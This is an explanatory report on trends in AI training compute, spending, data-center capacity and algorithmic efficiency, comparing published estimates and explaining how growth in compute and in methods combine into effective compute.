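Epoch AI found that the number of chips per training run had grown 1.69× a year since 2018, the length of runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Measured in orders of magnitude, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for about a quarter. The three rates multiply to 3.6×, less than the 4.2× measured directly for training compute, because many models are missing some of the data. For the models with complete data, the product grows 4.3× a year. Utilization may have added another 1.1×, but it was estimated for only 22 models.

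The same growth can be expressed in money:

training compute = spending on the run × computation per dollar

According to Epoch AI, the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5× a year and chip price-performance grows 1.49×. These multiply to 5.2×, close to the measured 5× annual growth in training compute. About three quarters of the growth, in orders of magnitude, comes from spending. The agreement is partly luck, since the price-performance figure only covers the years since 2023.

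The spending figure already includes longer runs. Epoch AI calculates a run's cost from the type and number of chips and how long the developer uses them, so doubling a run's length on the same chips doubles both its cost and its computation. Run length has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, so the 3.5× annual growth in cost is 1.4× from longer runs multiplied by 2.5× from higher spending per day. Multiplying by 1.4 again would count run length twice and give too high a figure, 7.3× a year. Run length would be a separate factor only if "cost" meant the purchase price of the whole cluster.

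An older cost estimate also fits if it is compared with a compute trend that includes the AlphaGo systems. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. With price-performance growing 30% to 37% a year, as Epoch AI estimated at the time, training compute would grow only 3.1× to 3.3× a year. The cost data include the AlphaGo systems, which were very expensive for their time, and training compute grew 3.3× a year in the trend that also includes them.

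Faster machines explain less of the growth in training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers more than 500 systems, and Epoch AI attributes the 2.5× annual growth in the leading systems' performance to 1.6× more chips and 1.6× faster chips. Training runs also get 1.4× longer each year, so training compute would grow 3.5× a year rather than 5×. Better utilization and the move to shorter number formats probably explain part of the difference. The samples also differ, because the supercomputer trend follows the ten most powerful machines, while the 5× figure follows the five largest models.

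### One training run and the whole industry

Even the largest training run uses a small part of the world's computing capacity. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have completed Grok 4's training in about 13 hours at a third of peak speed. The largest runs can therefore grow faster than total capacity for years by using a larger share of it.

| Quantity | Annual factor | Period |
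|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Installed computing power of Nvidia chips | 2.3× | Since 2019 |

The largest data center sets a rough limit on what a developer can train in one place. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Running it for three months at a third of peak speed would yield about 8×10²⁷ FLOP, 16 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But a company would have to devote the entire site to a single run, and Epoch AI notes that a data center may never operate as one training cluster. Developers can also link several sites, but so far they have done this only for runs well below the record size.

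The computing capacity of the largest data center also grows unevenly. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no data center to exceed Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027. It expected the largest site's capacity to return to trend around the start of 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents. A year without a larger site would therefore be weak evidence that the trend had ended.

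### Why seven months became nine

Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that computing capacity was doubling every seven months, and in October that it was doubling every nine months. The figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. The January trend starts in 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. The October trend starts in 2024, after the surge.

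A rough check shows that the choice of period is enough to explain the change. If sales grow 6× in one year and 2.5× in each of the next two, the total is 37.5×, or an average of 3.3× a year, which matches the January rate. Most of the slowdown had happened by 2024, though comparing the two headlines could suggest that it happened during 2026. Installed Nvidia computing power has grown 2.3× a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, so 2023 looks like the exception.

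Incomplete data had a smaller effect. The January series included Nvidia from 2022 and Google from the end of that year, but other chipmakers only from 2024. Adding them partway through makes growth look slightly faster, but Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because these chipmakers made up less than 10% of production when they entered the series.

Epoch AI found some evidence that sales have slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before a new generation of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Other suppliers were growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

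### What limits the growth

Run length will probably stop growing first. A company that wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and use better chips and methods. Suppose that chips and methods together improve by a factor g each year, and that a run keeps the ones it started with. A run that begins L years before the deadline then achieves a result proportional to

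L × g⁻ᴸ

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×, which makes g about 4 and L about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved 6× a year instead, the limit would fall to less than six months.

At the current growth of 1.4× a year, the largest runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, but they would then reach the limits on spending and supply sooner.

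Spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. In May, Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies had been raising their investment by about 70% a year. Multiplying that 1.7× growth by the 1.49× growth in price-performance gives 2.5×, which matches the growth in chip sales. By June, Epoch AI found that investment by five of these cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further increases would then require borrowing, new investors or much higher revenue.

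OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute can still grow faster than the industry's total. Once they hold most of the total, continuing to grow 4× a year would require investment to rise about 2.7× a year. Investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would then reach $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of current world output.

Power and chip supply also limit how quickly money can turn into compute. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold by early 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the buildings. OpenAI forecast that its own capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. By May 2026, shortages had already appeared, and the price of renting a GPU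 had risen about 30% that year.

The growth rate falls as each source of growth runs out:

| What has stopped growing | Annual factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Run length | 3.6× | 6.5 months |
| Run length and the largest runs' share of the world's chips | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Those two and spending on chips | 1.5× | 1.7 years |

### Whether growth can last until 2030

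Epoch AI's dashboard describes the trends in compute, cost and power as likely to continue through 2030. The case is strongest for the next year or two, because construction has begun on much of the capacity. If training compute grows 5× a year, the largest run would reach 2.8×10²⁸ FLOP in January 2028. Meta's Hyperion site could complete that run in a little over four months at a third of peak speed, if Meta finished the site on time and used all of it.

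Developers have also been able to raise the money so far. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helps explain why investors and cloud companies keep supporting the company.

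Past warnings of a slowdown also give some reason for caution about predicting one. In early 2022, Lohn and Musser projected costs from the 2018 rate of one doubling every 3.4 months, concluded that this growth was unsustainable and suggested that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right that the rate could not last, but the largest training runs have since grown several hundredfold because growth of 4× to 5× a year remained affordable.

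Still, the case for a slowdown before 2030 is stronger. If training compute kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, the largest run in mid-2030 would use 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP. At $2 an hour for an H100, Grok 4 cost about $400 million to train. If that cost grew 3.5× a year, the 2030 run would cost about $220 billion, slightly more than Carey thought the US government could spend on a single experiment. Even if it lasted nine months, the run would need about 100 million H100-equivalents, five times as many as the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

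The industry could supply that many chips if its sales kept growing 2.5× a year. But with price-performance growing 1.49× a year, investment would have to keep rising 70% a year, from about $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Revenue from AI might justify that investment if AI systems took over a large part of the economy's work by then. A forecaster who assumes 5× growth through 2030 to predict such systems is therefore partly assuming the result. Without that assumption, 5× is a reasonable rate until about early 2028, and a rate between 1.5× and 3.6× is more likely afterwards.

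## Algorithmic efficiency: how it is measured and why estimates differ so widely

If growth in training compute slows, AI progress will depend more on how much developers get out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency measures this by the training compute needed to reach a fixed result. If one method reaches a test score with 10²⁴ FLOP and a newer one reaches it with 2.5×10²³, efficiency has risen fourfold. Some studies report how long the required compute takes to halve, which equals the doubling time of efficiency.

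The term "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly misleading, because the measure normally includes better training data as well as better algorithms. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's page collecting its work on the subject, counts both.

Researchers measure the effect of a single change of method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the change reduces the compute needed to match the older method's result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated this gain for the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since about 2018. They predicted how well a transformer of a given size would perform, then calculated how much more compute an older design would need to do as well. The estimated gain for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP was 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×.

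Published growth rates for algorithmic efficiency range from about 1.3× to 60× a year, which correspond to doubling times of about 32 months and two months, respectively. They differ partly because the data are noisy and partly because the studies measure different things.

### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to follow a single result over time:

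1. Choose a score that some early model reached.
2. Find later models that reached it too, and estimate the training compute of each.
3. Keep the record holders, which used less compute than any model before them.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against time. The slope gives the rate of progress.

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI trained newer networks from public code and counted the operations each one performed before it matched AlexNet's score. AlexNet's five best guesses had included the right label for 79.1% of test images. By 2019, EfficientNet could match that score with 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months over seven years, a figure that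 Ajeya Cotra drew on for her 2020 forecast.

Small choices about training affected the measured gain. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how much the newer networks change at each training step, and this alone often raised those networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

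Progress was faster on other tasks. In machine translation, a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every six months. In Go, DeepMind cut the compute needed eightfold in about a year, but Hernandez and Brown cautioned against comparing one group's work over a short period with progress across a whole field.

The choice of target score can matter even more than the choice of task. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated halving times for several levels of accuracy. The compute needed to label 60% of images correctly on the first guess, slightly below AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to label 88% correctly halved every 0.67 months. Early networks might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so the first network to reach it efficiently appears to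 be an enormous advance. Hernandez and Brown had tried one higher score and found a halving time of 17 months, but they compared only two networks.

Tracking a fixed score also misses the progress that first made the score possible. AlexNet was the first network to reach its level of accuracy, and nobody knows how much compute older methods would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought that 44× might greatly understate the progress in image recognition.

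### Fitting performance against compute and date

Researchers can instead use every model with enough data, whatever score it reached, and estimate the effects of compute and time together:

1. Collect each model's performance, release date and training compute.
2. Assume a formula in which performance improves with compute and also with the date.
3. Find the constants that make the formula fit best.
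4. Calculate how much extra compute would have improved performance as much as one year did.

If a year improves performance as much as tripling the compute, algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this approach to image recognition and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They offered two explanations for why the earlier figure was longer, at 16 months. One was that AlexNet's score is easy by later standards, which makes progress look slower. The other was that Hernandez and Brown had run old networks on modern software, which gave those networks some of the benefit of later improvements. The second explanation is weaker, because both studies counted operations, and better software mostly changes how fast a chip performs them.

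For language models, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law with separate terms for model size and training data, and let both terms shrink over time:

loss = A × e^(−at) ÷ N^α + B × e^(−bt) ÷ D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training data, and t is the time in years. The fit determines the other constants. One year of progress reduces the data term as much as multiplying the data by e^(b ÷ β), so the efficiency with which models use data doubles every (β ÷ b) × ln 2 years. For parameters, the doubling time is (α ÷ a) × ln 2. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

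1 ÷ doubling time for compute = 1 ÷ doubling time for parameters + 1 ÷ doubling time for data

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, after comparing about 90 versions of it. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval roughly matches the 2× to 6× a year in Bengio and colleagues' report. The conference version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year, around a central estimate of 2.8× that most writers round to 3×.

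At the fitted rate, efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues noted that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Early models used too little training compute for a direct comparison, so the total depends on the formula being right.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Single benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are hard to use for long trends because new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Enough models had taken several of the same benchmarks to link them all, which made it possible to compare models that had no test in common. The researchers then assumed that

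capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share a training recipe but differ in compute. With k known, they could calculate b for every other model. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). They found that Δb was 0.297 and k was 0.168, which gives about 6× a year.

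Because k is part of an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect. The first two Llama generations give k values of 0.18 and 0.20, and rates of 5× and 4× a year respectively. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20× a year. The rate is higher because a lower k means that compute contributes less to capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Each generation has only four models, so an estimate for the whole industry is based on only twelve models. The estimates range from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×.

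Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, returned to tracking record holders, using models released between 2023 and 2025. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis, and fitted a line for each of twelve score levels. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgment was about 60×. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×.

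One reader objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The reader withdrew the objection but still considered the method unreliable, because its results varied so much and depended on choices that shouldn't matter. Their predictions still largely agreed. For one score level, Scher predicted that the compute needed would fall 20-fold by September 2026, and the reader predicted about 13-fold. The reader also accepted that 3× a year was too low for this kind of progress.

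Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter. He gives an extreme example of how comparing record holders can mislead. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after Grok 4 came out, performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million times a year. Ho's own best guess, for all training including the stages after pre-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He adds that these numbers might change from one day to the next.

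A more recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is much lower. It combines four estimates into a rate of 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. The estimate he considers most relevant measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it, so the combined figure is not strictly a rate for training. Tadepalli also modeled whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips or researchers. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, and all the other inputs together account for 24%.

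### Differences between laboratories

The formula in the 2024 language model study assumes that algorithm quality depends only on the date, so that all laboratories are equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could seriously distort the result, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

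If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula attributes all of the advantage to data and so underestimates algorithmic progress. The formula could also overestimate it. If a laboratory with better methods releases the leading model without using much data, while its rivals use more to keep up, data will look less useful than it is, and the formula will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

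Whitfill has some evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. If training data is the only input, that rate is b ÷ β. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the experiments are right and b stays the same, progress is about nine times slower than Ho and colleagues found. The compute needed would then halve every six years instead of every eight months.

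Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Such a large correction is also hard to believe, because halving every six years would mean less than a threefold gain between 2014 and 2023, while Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in translation in three years by comparing two systems directly. Whitfill's simulations suggest smaller errors. When true progress was 45% a year, moderate correlations between data and the quality of methods produced estimates of 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction.

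*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* largely avoids this bias because it estimates the benefit of compute from models that share a recipe, but that leaves it with very few models. Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign the compute or the algorithm.

### What the higher estimates include

The 2024 study covered only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training, which then teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems, can improve test scores a great deal. Ho lists a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at 3× a year, without explaining why. Multiplied by 3× for pre-training, that would make 9× a year, close to Ho's best guess. Outsiders can't check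 the estimate, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training.

Scher's estimate includes the benefits of post-training but generally leaves out the compute spent on it. He believes this was under a tenth of the pre-training compute for most of the models, so the omission probably has little effect. The compute that reasoning models use to answer questions is a larger concern. A developer can get a higher score from a smaller training run by having the model reason for longer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher's method counts this as a gain in efficiency.

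Developers can also train models specifically for benchmarks. If this raises scores faster than usefulness, benchmark-based estimates will be too high. Ho suspects the overestimate is slight, because models do apply some of what they learn to other tasks. The 2024 study is less vulnerable to this problem because it used loss on ordinary text. However, Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes loss on text held back from training as a poor guide to how models rank on benchmarks. Studies based on loss and studies based on benchmarks could therefore find different rates even if both were done correctly.

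Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, raises measured efficiency further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The apparent 30-fold gain leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which the smaller one depends on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled. Scher includes them, on the grounds that developers will use existing models to train new ones.

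### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Whether to include distilled models depends on what the estimate is for. Scher's figure describes how quickly the compute needed to catch up to a given capability level falls once some model has reached it. Forecasts of the most capable AI instead need the rate at which better methods would improve the best models if compute stayed the same.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable, can often learn how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A developer whose best model used 10²⁵ FLOP can distill it into one that uses less compute, but distillation won't produce a better model from another 10²⁵ FLOP. A rate of 60× a year for catching up is therefore compatible with a much lower rate at the frontier.

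Progress at the frontier could also be faster than progress in catching up. Hernandez and Brown argued that the largest gains often come before anyone has achieved a result. They suggested, for example, that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to AlphaGo's level could have taken a thousand times as much compute or more. No study of catching up would record that gain, because nobody ran the older system at that scale. To measure frontier progress directly, researchers would have to train old methods with modern amounts of compute, which is expensive, so they usually train small versions and extrapolate.

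### How much of the gain comes from data

Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain a rate of 10× a year. That rate would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but their designs are not very different. The best explanation he found came from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most "algorithmic progress" is really progress in data.

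Millidge starts his case by noting that developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages but now use carefully selected text and large amounts of synthetic data (text written by AI models) aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. He compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later Chinese model that performs far better although its design and training setup are nearly the same. Developers' spending also suggests that they value data highly. Surge AI, which supplies training data made by human experts, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

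In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by adding up known improvements. Apart from the transformer and the right settings for training it, he thinks better learning algorithms have improved compute efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He tested his account on nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, better use of the hardware 2.5× and better data 8×. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9× a year. The total comes from actual costs, but the breakdown is a guess by Byrnes, who says he is not an expert in training language models.

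Data probably explains less of the 2024 result. Collections of mathematics problems and expert answers help with benchmarks but should do little to help a model predict ordinary text, and the compute needed for that still halved every eight months. Ho also notes that some studies found fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers another explanation, that a few changes in method save more compute as training runs grow.

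Millidge proposes a direct test, in which researchers train old and new designs on both old and new data with equal compute. Yandex did something similar on a small scale, changing its data, model design and training settings one after another and training a model from scratch each time. It reports that better data selection and augmentation improved factual knowledge, mathematics and programming. But one company's experiments cannot show data's contribution across the industry.

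Gains from data differ from gains from algorithms in two ways that matter to forecasters. Better data mainly improves the tasks it covers, so a rate measured on mathematics and programming may be too high for other work. Better data also costs money, so the gains may slow if developers stop increasing their spending on it.

### The estimates as doubling times

The table lists the main estimates from slowest to fastest. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are 80% intervals, others are 90% or 95%, and the ranges from Tadepalli and *Rosetta Stone* summarize several estimates.

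| Source | What it covers | Annual factor | Doubling time | Range of doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms for language models since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3× | 32 months | Not given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months | Not given |
| Tadepalli | Training and running models, combined | 2.5× | 9 months | 4–20 months |
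| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 9 months | 4–25 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 2–22 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6× | 4.6 months | 2.1 months to no growth |
| Ho (2026) | All training, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 2.1–12 months |
| Scher, overall view | Catching up | 20× | 2.8 months | 1.6–12 months |
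| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 2 months | Not given |

For forecasts of the most capable models, about 3× a year is the most defensible starting point. Studies with different data and methods produce similar estimates, and the figure does not depend on distillation. Including post-training can justify a rate of up to 10×, but on weaker evidence. Rates of 10× to 20× are better for estimating how soon other developers could reproduce an existing model. The 60× figure is too sensitive to Scher's choice of weights to use for either purpose.

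How quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute matters for regulation, because some proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by 3× to 60× a year, and warns that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁴ FLOP about four years from now at 3× a year, or just over one year from now at 60×.

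## Effective compute: when growth in compute and in algorithms can be multiplied

Forecasters usually multiply growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency, so 5× and 3× a year become 15× a year. The product is the growth rate of effective compute, which is the training compute needed to match a model's performance with a reference year's methods. After two years at that rate, new models would perform as well as models trained with the original methods and 225 times the original compute.

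In an early version of this calculation, Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and image-recognition methods had become 25 times as efficient. They multiplied the two figures because researchers had more compute and could do more with each unit of it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply 1.5× a year for cheaper hardware, 2.5× for rising investment and 3× for algorithms, then round the result down from 11.25× to 10×. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives growth in effective compute of over 10× a year for pre-training, and over 30× with post-training included.

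### What independence requires

Multiplying the rates assumes that compute and algorithms improve independently, which requires two conditions. The first is that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of training compute, the new method's curve is then the old curve shifted left by a constant distance. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 would need a third of the compute whether the older method's run took 10²⁰ FLOP or 10²⁶. Scale-dependent improvements violate this condition because their gains grow with training compute.

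The second condition is that algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast compute grows. If researchers need more compute to discover better methods, slower growth in compute also slows the growth in efficiency.

Neither condition matters much for describing the past. If efficiency grew 3× a year among the largest models while their compute grew 5×, their effective compute grew 15× a year, whatever the cause. Forecasters make errors when they lower the growth rate of compute but leave the 3× unchanged, or when they measure efficiency on small models and apply the rate to large ones.

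Multiplying the two can also count a single gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a developer whose chips run at 60% of peak speed. The developer buys more chips, communication between them becomes harder, and utilization falls to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%, which they might record as a 1.5× improvement in algorithms. But an outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a constant utilization has already counted that improvement as compute.

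### Old and new methods side by side

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency assume that gains are the same at every scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check.

Hans Gundlach and six colleagues tested the assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (revised November 2026). They tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study of language models had estimated. If that gain was real, they should have been able to reproduce it by combining individual improvements.

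They started with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3. They replaced its modern components with older alternatives, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. A newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) gave 1.67×, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44×.

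The gains did not multiply. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before transformers, which processes text one token at a time. It was only 7.9 times as efficient. Reversing four improvements at once caused a loss of 1.33×, where the separate experiments predicted 3.55×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. An old component does badly among new ones designed to work without it, so putting it back exaggerates how much its replacement improved the whole.

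Gains from data and model design overlap in a similar way. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data alone improved efficiency 1.51× a year and better models alone 1.24×, which multiply to 1.87×. Changing both together improved efficiency only 1.57× a year. Over six years, that is a 15-fold gain, compared with the 43-fold gain implied by multiplying the separate rates.

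### Gains that grow with compute

A gain of 7.9× is far below 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the 7.9× by published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better datasets (3×), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×), and mixture-of-experts designs (2×), which use only part of the network for each token. The total was still only 76×.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to see how each design improved with compute. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted the rest:

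transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

Ten times as much training compute reduces the transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%, so the LSTM falls further behind as training compute increases. If we set the two losses equal, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain rises with training compute C as C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39.

The other large scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Under a rule from 2020, named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. Under a rule from 2022, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, the same developer would make the model 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. The two rules diverge as compute grows, so following the older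 one wastes a growing share of the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget.

| Change | Gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that save the same factor at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

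The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. The reconstruction implies that efficiency grew 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8× in the 2024 study. The reconstructed total is lower than 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, and the gap might come from data, many small improvements or errors in the fitted slopes. The paper's first version gave a total of more than 20,000×, partly because it extrapolated further, to about 10²³ FLOP.

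Scale dependence could matter even more than these figures suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that estimated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, one at 7× for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

### Measured progress without new inventions

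A simple example shows how one invention can produce years of measured progress. The first version of Gundlach's paper, as Epoch AI reported it, put the transformer's gain over the LSTM at 6.3× for 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× for 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. If the gain rises as a power of compute, the power is

log(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ log(30) ≈ 0.42

which is close to the 0.39 from the current version's slopes. Suppose that a developer switches to transformers and never improves the method again, but uses 5 times as much compute every year. The gain over LSTMs then rises by 5^0.42, or 1.97× a year. A study that compares each year's model with an LSTM would report that algorithmic efficiency was doubling annually, although nobody had invented anything since the switch.

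Effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, grows 5 × 1.97 = 9.8× a year. If compute growth falls to 2.24× a year, which makes its doubling time twice as long, the algorithmic gain rises by only 2.24^0.42, or 1.40× a year, so effective compute grows 3.1×. A forecaster who treats the two rates as independent would multiply 2.24 by 1.97 and expect 4.4×.

| Annual growth in training compute | Effective compute, if efficiency still grows 1.97× | Effective compute, if the gain depends on scale | Years to a millionfold increase |
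|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 9.8× | 9.8× | 6.0 in both cases |
| 2.24× | 4.4× | 3.1× | 9.3 or 12.1 |
| 1.5× | 2.9× | 1.8× | 12.8 or 24 |
| None | 2.0× | None | 20.4 or never |

The forecasts agree as long as compute keeps growing 5× a year, so data from a period of steady growth can't show which one is right. They diverge most when compute grows slowly. If only chip price-performance improves, at about 1.5× a year, assuming that algorithms improve independently of compute cuts the forecast time to a millionfold increase in effective compute almost in half.

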